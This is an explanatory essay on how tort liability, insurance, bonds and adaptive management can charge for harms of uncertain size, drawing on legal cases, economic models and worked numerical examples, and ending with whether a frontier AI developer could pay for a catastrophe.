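# Liability, insurance and assurance bonds for harms of unknown size, and their use for advanced AI

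## Charging for a harm whose size is unknown

Liability, insurance requirements, assurance bonds and adaptive management are four ways to make those who run a dangerous activity bear, or at least respond to, the harm it may do to others. Governments have applied them to oil wells, mines and nuclear power stations, and lawyers, economists and legislators have proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The hard cases are activities that might do very great harm when nobody can say how likely or how large that harm would be. Economists' standard answer to ordinary pollution is a tax equal to the damage, but setting that tax requires an estimate of the damage.

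### External cost

An external cost falls on people outside the transaction that produces it. The usual example is factory smoke. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described smoke in large towns as a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" that included damage to buildings and vegetables and the cost of washing clothes, cleaning rooms and providing extra artificial light. The factory owner pays for none of this, so he makes more smoke than he would if he had to pay these costs. *Externalities* (Helbling 2017) makes the general point that a firm produces too much when its private cost is smaller than the social cost, which is the cost to everybody.

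Internalising an external cost means making whoever causes the harm bear its cost, so that they take it into account when deciding what to do. Pigou proposed a tax for this purpose, and a bounty for activities that benefit others without charge. Economists took from him the rule that the tax should equal the cost of the harm to others. The owner of a coal furnace can then pay the tax, burn less coal or fit a better furnace, and will presumably choose whichever is cheapest.

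*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) started from the same smoking factory and questioned Pigou's treatment of it. Coase argued that the people affected can sometimes settle the matter by bargaining, without a tax. According to Helbling, this requires well-defined property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or one-sided information. A hazard of unknown size does not meet the last condition. People who live beside a new kind of chemical plant cannot name the sum they would accept for a danger that neither they nor the firm can describe, and they may be unable to check whether the firm takes the care it promises.

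### Known odds, disputed odds and unknown outcomes

Smoke does steady damage, and a patient investigator could measure it by adding up the laundry bills. For an accident that may never happen, the relevant figure is the expected harm, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A tax on a dangerous activity would have to equal this figure. Whether anyone can calculate it depends on what people know about the activity, and there are three cases to distinguish.

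**Known odds.** Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, borrowed an example from champagne making. Nobody can tell which bottles will burst, but in any producer's cellar a nearly constant and known proportion will. The loss is therefore a fixed cost, like wages, and the producer passes it on to the customer. It hardly matters whether the proportion is large or small. A producer with too few bottles for the proportion to hold steady can pool losses with other producers, which Knight points out is the principle of insurance.

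**Disputed odds.** A tax on electricity generation would need an estimate of how much each technology harms health and the environment, and researchers have produced many. Stirling (2010), in *Keep it complex*, compared 63 studies of these harms. Many of them gave no range of uncertainty, or a tiny one, so a minister who read only one study would have found a usable number. But the results differed by many orders of magnitude across studies, and the ranges overlapped so much that they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Stirling considers this one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison, so the spread is hard to attribute to inexperience. More data might not narrow it either, because experts can also disagree about which harms to count and how to value them.

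**Unknown outcomes.** Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed inert and harmless until scientists found that they were interfering with the ozone layer. Stirling notes that in the early stages nobody had formally listed this as a possible risk. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first clear warning to 1974, but notes that people may have missed earlier clues. Until somebody thought of ozone, a tax on CFCs set at expected harm would have left out this harm, however carefully it was calculated. However, the same study collects many cases in which regulators ignored warnings, some of them strong.

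Deep uncertainty means that nobody can give agreed probabilities for the outcomes, as with both the power stations and the CFCs. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity, though Stirling keeps "ambiguity" for disagreements about how to frame the question. Knight's criterion is that there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". A champagne bottle can be grouped with thousands of others, but a manufacturer's decision to enlarge his works is so nearly unique that no table of similar decisions would yield a useful frequency. Knight also thought the difference was a matter of degree, since no two buildings exposed to fire are quite alike and probably no decision is without any basis of comparison.

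This distinction matters because people can name different probabilities for the same harm with equal justification, and the choice between them may determine the size of the tax. One objection is that a regulator who has to set a tax can always name a probability. Knight himself illustrated this with a man who must bet on the next draw from an urn, knowing only that it holds red and black balls, and who therefore has to treat the two colours as equally likely.

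### A worked example

A hypothetical firm has assets of $2 billion and runs an activity that might cause $50 billion of harm. Informed people put the chance of that harm between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 per year. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance.

Expected harm is the chance multiplied by 50 billion, which comes to 5 million dollars a year at the low end and 500 million at the high end. The precaution removes half of that, so it saves between 2.5 million and 250 million a year. It pays for itself if

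chance × 50 billion × ½ > 30 million,

that is, if the annual chance exceeds 0.0012, or about 1 in 830. This threshold lies well inside the disputed range. At 1 in 10,000 the precaution wastes 27.5 million a year, while at 1 in 100 it is a bargain, with a net gain of 220 million.

Suppose the regulator, like the man with the urn, settles on a middle figure. If she gives equal weight to the two ends of the range, the chance is 0.505 per cent, expected harm is about 252 million a year, and the precaution is well worth its price. If she instead takes the midpoint in orders of magnitude, the chance is 0.1 per cent and expected harm is 50 million a year. The precaution then saves 25 million, which is less than its price. Both methods are reasonable, but the first gives a tax about five times as large as the second.

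It would take a long time to learn the true chance of an accident from experience. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, and the years are independent, the firm has roughly a 74 per cent chance of going thirty years without an accident. Its record would then look much like that of a firm whose true chance was 1 in 10,000.

The regulator could also decide without probabilities. One decision rule Stirling mentions for such cases is to minimise regret, which means choosing the option whose worst mistake costs least. At worst, buying the precaution wastes 27.5 million and refusing it forgoes 220 million, so the rule favours buying. But this result depends on the top of the range, which is the figure people dispute most. If the pessimists' highest estimate had been 1 in 800, refusing would have forgone at most 1.25 million, and the rule would have favoured doing nothing. In either case, the regulator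 can use the rule to judge whether the precaution is sensible, but not to set the amount of a tax.

### Two principles and what they leave open

Environmental policy has two well-known principles for harms of unknown size. Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever pollutes bears the cost of the pollution. Under the precautionary principle, regulators act to prevent a potential harm without waiting for certainty about it. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The European Environment Agency observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign, whereas the costs of inaction are vaguer, more scattered and further off. Some such rule is useful in practice because a regulator who weighs only the most evident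 costs is likely to wait.

Costanza and Cornwell (1992), in *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, complained that neither principle settles how much to charge or when. Attempts to apply the polluter-pays principle had failed on both questions because the ecological damage was so uncertain, and the precautionary principle did not specify how many resources to commit or which possible harms to guard against. In the example, someone who fully accepts both principles still does not know whether the firm owes 5 million a year or 500 million, or whether it should pay now or after an accident.

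### Four tools and three questions

A government that cannot estimate a harm in advance can wait until it happens and then charge for it. Pigou's examples include the British National Insurance Act, under which employers, local authorities or water companies could be made to pay the extra expense of exceptionally high sickness in a district if their neglect had caused it. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, worked out what a government gains by waiting.

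In Shavell's model, a firm carries on x units of an activity, gains b(x) from it, and causes expected harm of y per unit. The best level of activity is the one at which the firm's gain from one more unit equals the harm that unit causes, so that b′(x) = y. A tax matched to each firm's own y would lead every firm to that level. But for an oil tanker, y depends on the strength of the hull and on the fisheries and beaches along the route, and Shavell assumes that the state cannot adjust the tax for such factors. It must set one rate for all firms, and the best single rate is the average of y. Safe tankers then carry too little oil and dangerous ones too much. In a second version, firms can also take precautions, such as training the crew or hiring a pilot boat, but none do, because the tax on each unit of oil is the same either way.

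Under liability, the state only has to measure the spill that happens. If victims sue with probability s, the firm expects to pay sy per unit. This amount rises with the firm's own danger and falls with its own precautions, but it is too small whenever s is below 1. Liability therefore does better than the tax once s passes some threshold. In the model, the best combination is full liability plus a tax that only makes up for the suits victims don't bring. Shavell conjectures that the tax may suit air pollution, where one firm's emissions are about as harmful as another's and victims can rarely prove the source, and that liability may suit oil spills, crane accidents and most other harms. His longer article, *The Corrective Tax versus Liability* (2011), adds that liability is cheaper to administer because courts apply it only when harm occurs.

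The result is less reassuring under deep uncertainty. The model assumes that the state knows the average of y and that every firm knows its own y and acts on it. If nobody knows y, liability shifts the job of estimating it from the state to the firm. A manager who puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 will refuse the 30-million-dollar precaution, while one who puts it at 1 in 830 or higher has reason to buy it, at least if the firm would have to pay for all the harm.

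The example firm, with 2 billion dollars, could not pay for a harm of 50 billion. Charging in advance has an advantage here, as Shavell notes in passing, because a firm can often pay the expected harm in full even when it could never pay for the actual harm. The example firm could pay the expected harm of 50 million dollars a year, but after the accident it could pay at most 4 per cent of the loss.

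The tools differ in when the firm pays, who has to estimate the harm, and who bears the loss if the estimate is wrong. The table includes the tax for comparison.

| Tool | When the firm pays | Who estimates the harm | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on expected harm | Before, every year | Regulator | The firm if the estimate is too high, the public if it is too low |
| Tort liability | After the harm | Firm beforehand, court afterwards | The firm up to its assets, victims beyond them |
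| Insurance requirement | Before, in premiums | Insurer | The insurer up to the limit of the policy, then the firm and victims |
| Assurance bond | Before, as a deposit it may get back | Regulator | The firm if the bond is too large, the public if it is too small |
| Adaptive management | Throughout, in monitoring and changed operations | Regulator, repeatedly, from new evidence | The public while the rules are too lax, the firm while they are too strict |

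An insurance requirement is normally added to liability, since the policy covers what a court would make the firm pay. It replaces a rare, ruinous bill with a yearly premium, provided that some insurer will set a price when the chance of harm is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. An assurance bond is money that the firm posts before it starts and recovers if the feared harm does not occur. The size of the bond does not depend on the chance of harm, but somebody must still estimate how bad the worst case is. Unlike the other approaches, adaptive management puts no price on the harm. The regulator lets the activity go ahead under rules designed to produce evidence, and revises them as the evidence comes in. This is most useful when the harm appears gradually, and least useful when the first clear evidence would be the 50-billion-dollar accident.

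## Tort liability under uncertainty: fault and strict liability

In Shavell's comparison of liability with a tax, the firm paid for whatever harm it caused, however careful it had been. Courts usually require more than proof that the defendant caused harm. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, explains that a tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract. Car accidents, medical malpractice and a punch in the face can all lead to tort claims. In an ordinary claim for carelessness, the claimant must show that each of four things is more likely than not: the defendant owed her a duty of care, he breached it, the breach caused her injury, and she suffered damage. In American courts a judge decides what the duty was, and a jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it.

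Breach and causation are hard to prove when nobody knows how dangerous an activity is. A court can't judge whether a firm took enough care without some idea of the danger the firm should have guarded against. To establish causation, it also has to trace the injury to the defendant, sometimes decades later.

### The Hand formula

Under negligence, people are liable only for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, six barges broke loose in New York harbour soon after two men from a tug adjusted some mooring lines. One of the barges, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the day before and nobody aboard noticed the leak, so she sank with her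 cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether her owner had also been careless, which would reduce what the owner could recover.

Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into this formula. He reasoned that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. Given the wartime traffic, he concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking, and the tug's owner and charterer bore the rest.

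Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, takes P to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of the loss. The formula then compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it avoids, as in the earlier example of a hypothetical firm that could spend $30 million a year to halve the chance of a $50 billion accident. If the firm refuses and the accident happens, the verdict depends on which estimate of the accident's probability the court accepts.

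| Annual chance of the accident | Expected harm avoided per year | Verdict on the firm that refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (lowest estimate) | $2.5 million | Not negligent |
| 1 in 1,000 (midpoint in orders of magnitude) | $25 million | Not negligent |
| 1 in 198 (average of the two ends) | $126 million | Negligent |
| 1 in 100 (highest estimate) | $250 million | Negligent |

The verdict flips at about 1 in 830, so each side can call a competent expert whose figure wins the case.

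An accident is evidence about the odds. Someone who thought annual odds of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely should, after an accident in the first year, be about 99 per cent confident in the higher figure. But negligence depends on what the firm should have believed before the accident, and jurors may find it hard to ignore what happened. In discussing how juries might estimate such risks when they set damages, Weil accepts that a failure can reveal what a firm knew or should have known, but he says juries should not read too much into it, because the firm did not know that this failure would occur.

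A firm that cannot predict the verdict may take too little care or too much. Suppose a court would certainly clear the firm if it had bought the precaution, and would find it negligent with probability q if it had not. Leaving aside whether the firm could pay the damages, it saves money by buying the precaution if

chance × 50 billion × q > 30 million.

The precaution is worth its price only if the chance is above 1 in 830. If q is 1, the firm buys it whenever it estimates the chance at more than 1 in 1,667. If q is one quarter, the firm buys it only if it estimates the chance at more than 1 in 417.

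### What strict liability leaves to the firm

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, whether or not it took reasonable care. The claimant must still prove that the defendant caused the harm and how large it was, but the court does not have to estimate how likely the accident was. The firm has to make that estimate before the accident. Its managers may be wrong, but they probably know more about their plant than a jury does, and the firm bears the cost of underestimating the danger.

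This matters most for precautions that courts cannot easily examine. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because a claimant would struggle to prove a clear need for a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any crane accident, so it has reason to replace the crane. A court may also be unaware that a precaution exists, such as a new test for predicting the dangers of blasting. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, applies the argument to safety research and concludes that a firm liable only for negligence will do too little of it if courts leave the scale of research out of the standard of care. For a poorly understood hazard, research may be the most useful precaution.

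Strict liability also makes a firm pay for the added harm from doing more of an activity, even when it takes proper care. Economists separate the level of care, such as how cautiously someone drives, from the level of activity, such as how many miles she drives. In Shavell's example, proper care costs a driver $50 a trip, and each trip still causes $70 of expected harm to others. A trip is therefore worth making only if its benefit exceeds $120, and a driver who is strictly liable would make only those trips. Under the negligence rule, a careful driver doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so she makes every trip worth more than $50 to her.

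The hypothetical firm has the same incentive on a larger scale. Suppose its activity earns $200 million a year and the true chance of an accident is 1 in 100. The precaution costs $30 million and leaves $250 million a year of expected harm. Under negligence, the firm takes the precaution, keeps $170 million and continues operating. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $80 million a year, so it would do better to close.

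Courts could treat too much activity as negligence, but they rarely do. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce, and Shavell doubts that they have the information to do so.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that these results assume rational actors with perfect information and courts that work properly. Strict liability leaves the estimate to the party with the best access to evidence, but even that party may lack the evidence to make it well.

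### Which activities are abnormally dangerous

American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous. They often take their tests from the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners. The Restatement (Second) lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to other people or their property
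- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to remove the risk by reasonable care
- the extent to which the activity is uncommon
- its unsuitability to the place where it is carried on
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

The Restatement (Third) reduces these to two requirements. The activity must create a "foreseeable and highly significant risk" of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting is the standard example.

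A judge therefore still faces uncertainty about the odds when she decides which rule to apply. She does not have to estimate the cost of each precaution, but she must say whether the risk is highly significant, and an optimist and a pessimist may answer differently. Courts also disagree about how much danger reasonable care can remove. In *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (N.D. Ill. 1987), a railway sued the manufacturer that had shipped acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, after a tank car leaked thousands of gallons of it near Chicago. About 3,000 people had to leave their homes temporarily, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. The trial court held the manufacturer strictly liable. The appeals court reversed this in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner, which held that the manufacturer had not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity (Sykes 2007). Posner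 reasoned that careful handling can prevent such leaks, so negligence was an adequate rule.

Shavell accepts the American rule's requirement that an activity be dangerous, because strict liability can achieve the most where much risk remains after ordinary care. He rejects its requirement that the activity be uncommon. A blasting firm's decision about safety training does not depend on how many other firms blast, and common activities cause harm more often. He found no such requirement in the other countries he examined, including England, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil. Under the American rule, strict liability might apply to a dangerous new technology at first, then stop applying as more people adopt it.

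### Product liability

Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defect in its product, and the claimant need not show that making the product was abnormally dangerous. If one bottle in a million leaves the factory cracked and injures someone, the manufacturer pays even if its inspections were excellent. For a defective design or an inadequate warning, however, courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonable or whether the manufacturer should have known of the danger, which is similar to what they ask in negligence cases.

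Customers differ from strangers because they can refuse to buy. Shavell uses restaurants and food poisoning to show when this protects them. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses business and liability adds nothing. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that improves its hygiene cannot charge more for it, so without liability no restaurant has a reason to improve. If they misjudge even the average, a negligence rule makes restaurants take care, but diners still eat out too much or too little. Strict liability puts the expected cost of illness into the price of the meal, so diners' beliefs matter less. The argument is strong for a product of unknown danger, because its buyers can hardly know the risk. It does not cover injuries that money cannot compensate, such as death.

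| Rule | What the claimant proves besides causation and damage | Who decides whether a precaution was worth its cost | Who bears the harm that remains after reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Duty and breach | The firm beforehand, then the court | Victims |
| Strict liability | That the activity falls under the rule | The firm | The firm |
| Product liability | A defect in manufacture, design or warning | The firm for manufacture; largely the court for design and warnings | The maker if the product was defective, otherwise the injured person |

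### Harm that appears decades later

Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure. By then, witnesses may have died, employers may have lost their records, and the managers who chose the material may have retired. A limitation period that began at exposure would often expire before the victim fell ill, so many legal systems start it when the victim discovers the injury or should have discovered it.

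Strict liability works better than negligence when many years have passed, because the court does not have to work out what a careful firm would have done thirty years earlier. But the claimant must still identify whose product injured her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1980, Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that drug companies sold to prevent miscarriage. The cancer that DES may cause in daughters takes at least ten or twelve years to appear, and Sindell did not know which company had made the drug her mother took. Most similar cases were still pending, but in all but two of those already decided, the claimants had lost because they could not identify the manufacturer.

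### Harm with many possible causes

California already had a rule for defendants who were equally likely to have caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had negligently fired towards the claimant, and nobody could tell whose shot hit his eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and since neither could, both were liable for the whole injury. Applying this rule in *Sindell* would have been unfair, because about 200 companies had made DES, only five were before the court, and possibly none of the five had made the pills in question.

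The court instead divided liability by market share. If a claimant sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each pays a fraction of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES after the claimant was born.

Suppose a company sold a tenth of the drug and 1,000 daughters each suffered $1 million of damage. The company probably injured about 100 of them, but the chance that it injured any particular daughter is only 10 per cent, so under the usual standard of proof it pays nothing. The same is true of any other company with less than half the market. Under the market-share rule, if all 1,000 daughters sue, the company pays a tenth of each claim, or $100 million in total, which is about the amount of harm it did.

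Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay a woman it had very probably never harmed, and that the majority had not said what share was "substantial". His first objection is strong as a matter of justice between two parties, but weaker if the aim is to make companies pay for the harm they cause, because each company's total payments roughly match that harm. The rule also works only if the products are equally dangerous. All the companies made DES to the same formula, but asbestos products vary in the type and amount of fibre, and many American courts have refused to extend the rule to them.

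Proportional liability applies the same idea when the alternative cause is nature or chance. If a chemical raises the number of cancers among 1,000 exposed people from 10 to 14, the chance that it caused any one of these cancers is 4 in 14, or 29 per cent, so no patient receives damages under the usual standard. If the number instead rises from 10 to 25, the chance is 60 per cent and all 25 patients receive full damages, although the chemical caused only 15 of the cancers. Under proportional liability, the firm would pay each patient 29 per cent of her loss in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, and so would pay for the harm it caused in both. Strict liability alone would not achieve this, because patients would no longer have to prove fault but would still have to prove causation.

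### Harm that nobody could foresee

Negligence does not cover a danger that no reasonable person would have suspected. Strict liability could cover it, but courts often limit strict liability to foreseeable harm. Shavell describes an English case, *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), in which a chemical from a tannery had polluted a city's water. The court held that the tannery was not strictly liable because it could not reasonably have foreseen the pollution. If it had foreseen the danger, it would have been liable even though tanning was common in the area. The Restatement (Third) also requires a foreseeable risk for strict liability.

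In product liability the corresponding rule is the state-of-the-art defence, which protects a maker from liability for a danger that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available when it sold the product. Supporters argue that liability cannot induce a firm to avoid a danger it could not have known about. Critics reply that knowledge depends partly on how hard firms look. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey denied the defence to asbestos makers, partly because an industry's own spending on safety research helps to determine the state of the art. Two years later the court confined that decision to its circumstances. In 1988 the Supreme Court of California held that makers of prescription drugs should not be strictly liable for defective designs, and limited their duty to warn to dangers that were known or scientifically knowable when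 they sold the drug. It feared that wider liability would discourage new medicines.

Of these rules, only strict liability without the defence would have held the makers of CFCs liable for damage to the ozone layer that nobody had imagined when they began production. It might also have encouraged them to study where the gases went, though they could not have budgeted for a specific harm they had not thought of. The defence would not help the hypothetical firm, because its $50 billion accident is foreseeable and people disagree only about the odds.

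### The case for negligence

A negligence rule lets people continue a useful activity if they take reasonable care. This is valuable when the activity benefits people who do not pay for it, as a vaccine protects the neighbours of those who receive it. A strictly liable firm pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it may give up an activity that is worth having. Shavell doubts the general complaint that strict liability discourages useful activity because, on his account, a firm made to pay for harm gives up only activities whose benefits fall short of their full costs. His argument assumes that the firm receives those benefits and knows the expected harm. In the earlier example, a manager who put the chance of harm at 1 in 100 would close a business that earned $200 million a year. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000, closing it would avoid only $5 million a year in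 expected harm.

The negligence rule also gives victims more reason to protect themselves, for instance by wearing reflective clothing when walking at night, because they bear the losses that careful injurers cause. Shavell proved that no rule based only on care and harm can give both sides the right incentives about their levels of activity, since each side would have to bear the whole loss. The choice between negligence and strict liability therefore depends on whose behaviour matters more. There is little that people living near a dangerous plant could usefully change about their ordinary lives. Shavell uses this reasoning to explain why strict liability already covers unusually hazardous activities and the keeping of wild animals.

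Negligence also has the advantage of producing public standards. After *Carroll Towing*, barge owners in New York knew that they should normally keep someone aboard during working hours. A court applying strict liability would only have had to establish causation and add up the damage, and other owners would have learned nothing about what precautions to take. But Hand could draw on decisions about drifting vessels going back to 1843. A court trying the first $50 billion accident would have no such decisions to work from, and it could set a standard only after the harm had occurred.

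Defenders of strict liability argue that this lack of experience is a reason to prefer it. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of a 1980 article by the economist Mario Rizzo, reports his view that courts cannot find the efficient level of care when technology is changing, and that tort law should not try to. Courts have less to determine under strict liability, and Rizzo denied that it would necessarily widen the scope of liability. Claimants must still prove causation, and some in the early DES cases lost because they could not do so.

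## Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

A claimant may win an award that the defendant does not have the money to pay. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets, including any insurance, are too small to cover the damages a court could award. Damages beyond what the firm can pay do not deter it. Shavell worked out how such a firm behaves in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

### The judgment-proof model

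Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, h the harm an accident would do, and y the firm's assets, which are smaller than h. The efficient level of care is the one that minimises the total cost to everybody,

x + p(x) × h.

A strictly liable firm can lose only y, so if it cares about average profit it minimises

x + p(x) × y.

The hypothetical firm from the earlier sections has $2 billion and might cause $50 billion of harm, so it counts only 4 per cent of the harm that a precaution prevents. It will buy a precaution only if each dollar spent prevents at least $25 of expected harm. The available precaution costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of the accident.

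| Annual chance of the accident | Expected harm prevented per year | Firm's saving under strict liability | Firm's saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2.5 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $25 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 1 in 198 | $126 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 100 | $250 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The firm does not spend the $30 million, whichever estimate is right. Under strict liability, it would do so only if the annual chance of harm exceeded 3 per cent. Better evidence about the odds would therefore not change its decision unless it showed the activity to be far more dangerous than the pessimists believe.

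Taking care saves a firm more under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable at all, whereas under strict liability it only becomes less likely to be liable. At odds of 1 in 100, a strictly liable firm would buy the precaution only if it had at least $6 billion of assets, but a firm liable for negligence would need only $3 billion. Shavell proves more generally that under negligence, firms start to take efficient care at some level of assets below the harm they might cause, and that firms with assets below that level behave the same way under either rule.

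This advantage depends on a predictable verdict. If a court would find the firm negligent only half the time, taking care saves the firm no more under negligence than under strict liability. The chance of a negligence finding may be even lower when experts disagree about the odds. Shavell also treats care as effort that does not use up the firm's assets. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn 2002) found that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence. For the example firm this correction is small, since the $30 million cost of care is only 1.5 per cent of its assets.

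Low assets also distort a firm's decision whether to carry on the activity. Suppose again that the activity earns $200 million a year and the chance of an accident is 1 in 100. Under strict liability, a firm that could pay for all the harm would close. A firm with only $2 billion to lose expects to pay $20 million a year, so it continues without the precaution and keeps $180 million, while causing $500 million a year of expected harm. It would do the same under the negligence rule, because taking the precaution would leave it with only $170 million.

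The firm also would not pay for a measure that cut the damage from $50 billion to $10 billion without changing the odds, because it would lose $2 billion either way. Larger awards would have no effect for the same reason. The firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because at a fair price 96 per cent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

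### Evidence from polluters

American pollution law offers a good test of whether firms behave like this. Under a 1980 statute called Superfund, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can make the owners or operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up. An average clean-up costs $43 million, but some claims run into billions. The agency claimed $3.6 billion from one company, Asarco, which filed for bankruptcy and paid only a fraction of the claim.

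Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries, companies owned by a parent company. Limited liability normally protects the parent, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's clean-up. Some courts held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Others did so only if the parent had abused the corporate form, for instance by using the subsidiary for fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting facility itself.

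Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this decision as a natural experiment. They used records from 1994 to 2003 to compare plants in the regions where parents gained protection with plants in the regions that already had the narrow rule. About half the plants were in each group. They also made comparisons among plants that shared a parent company and among plants that used the same chemicals, so that a change affecting one company or one chemical everywhere would not distort the result.

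In the five years after the decision, toxic releases into the ground rose by 5 to 9 per cent in the newly protected group relative to the other. Plants in that group also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer process changes to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. Akey and Appel found no detectable change in output or employment, which suggests that releases rose because the firms took less care, not because they produced more. The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The model predicts this because a parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay.

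Plants report their own emissions, but the EPA audits them and can fine them for false reports, though not for high emissions. The agency may also have pursued near-bankrupt subsidiaries less often after the decision, which would have given them a second reason to take less care. The study is strong evidence of the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect is harder to apply to catastrophes, because the decision changed only one part of the liability for routine pollution and left other waste-disposal rules in force.

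A large firm can also have a company with few assets do its dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argued that diseases which appear decades after exposure give firms a reason and the time to do this. They found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small American firms grew faster in hazardous industries than the overall trend would suggest, and they took this as a sign that larger firms were shedding hazardous tasks to avoid paying damages.

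Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, accept that firms evade liability but point out that Ringleb and Wiggins's study did not separate subsidiaries from independent companies. A new subsidiary in a dangerous trade may well exist to shield its parent from liability, whereas an independent firm may have entered for some other reason. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that tort liability may be a poor way to control such hazards, but Hansmann and Kraakman argue that one could equally conclude that limited liability is the problem.

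*Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, reported a similar pattern where employees were exposed to hazardous materials, with firms keeping fewer stages of production in-house and small firms producing more. Ringleb worked on both studies, so their findings are not fully independent. Scholars also dispute how far the practice has spread. LoPucki argued in *The Death of Liability* that firms could use secured debt and asset-poor subsidiaries to defeat the liability system. According to Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, the law professor James White replied that the data showed no growth in such techniques.

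### Could a frontier developer pay?

Frontier AI developers may look too rich for this model to apply to them. In October 2026 an opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, summarised press reports about the plan by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to sell shares on the stock market. The company reportedly hoped to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. It had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of which it could not cancel. These figures are second-hand, and the company had not yet published its prospectus.

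If the company still held the $100 billion, it could pay for a $50 billion accident in cash. But its computing commitments average about $52 billion a year, so they alone would use up the new money in two years unless revenue covered them. A $500 billion accident would exceed the cash even before any was spent. The draft prospectus also reportedly warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and no company could pay for harm on that scale.

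A firm's valuation is the price of a share multiplied by the number of shares. It reflects what investors expect the firm to earn in future, so it is not money the firm can use to pay victims. To turn it into cash, the firm has to sell new shares or borrow against those expected earnings, and both become difficult after a disaster. Customers may leave, and regulators may order the firm to withdraw the product that was going to earn the money. Investors would also know that much of any new money would go to claimants.

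Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion, of which $100 billion is cash, and causes $500 billion of harm. If its business kept its value, it could sell shares and pay in full. If the business lost 90 per cent of its value, the firm would have $290 billion, including its cash, and victims would have to share this with other creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman explain that in an American bankruptcy, tort victims rank behind secured lenders and share with ordinary creditors in proportion to their claims. If computing suppliers had ordinary claims of $200 billion, they and the victims would each recover about 41 per cent of what they were owed, which for the victims would be about $207 billion.

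However, the shareholders in this example lost $2 trillion, four times the harm, even though the victims recovered less than half of their losses. The best argument against treating a valuable developer as judgment-proof is that its owners' potential losses deter it, and these may be far larger than what victims can collect. On this view, a high valuation encourages care even though it does little for compensation.

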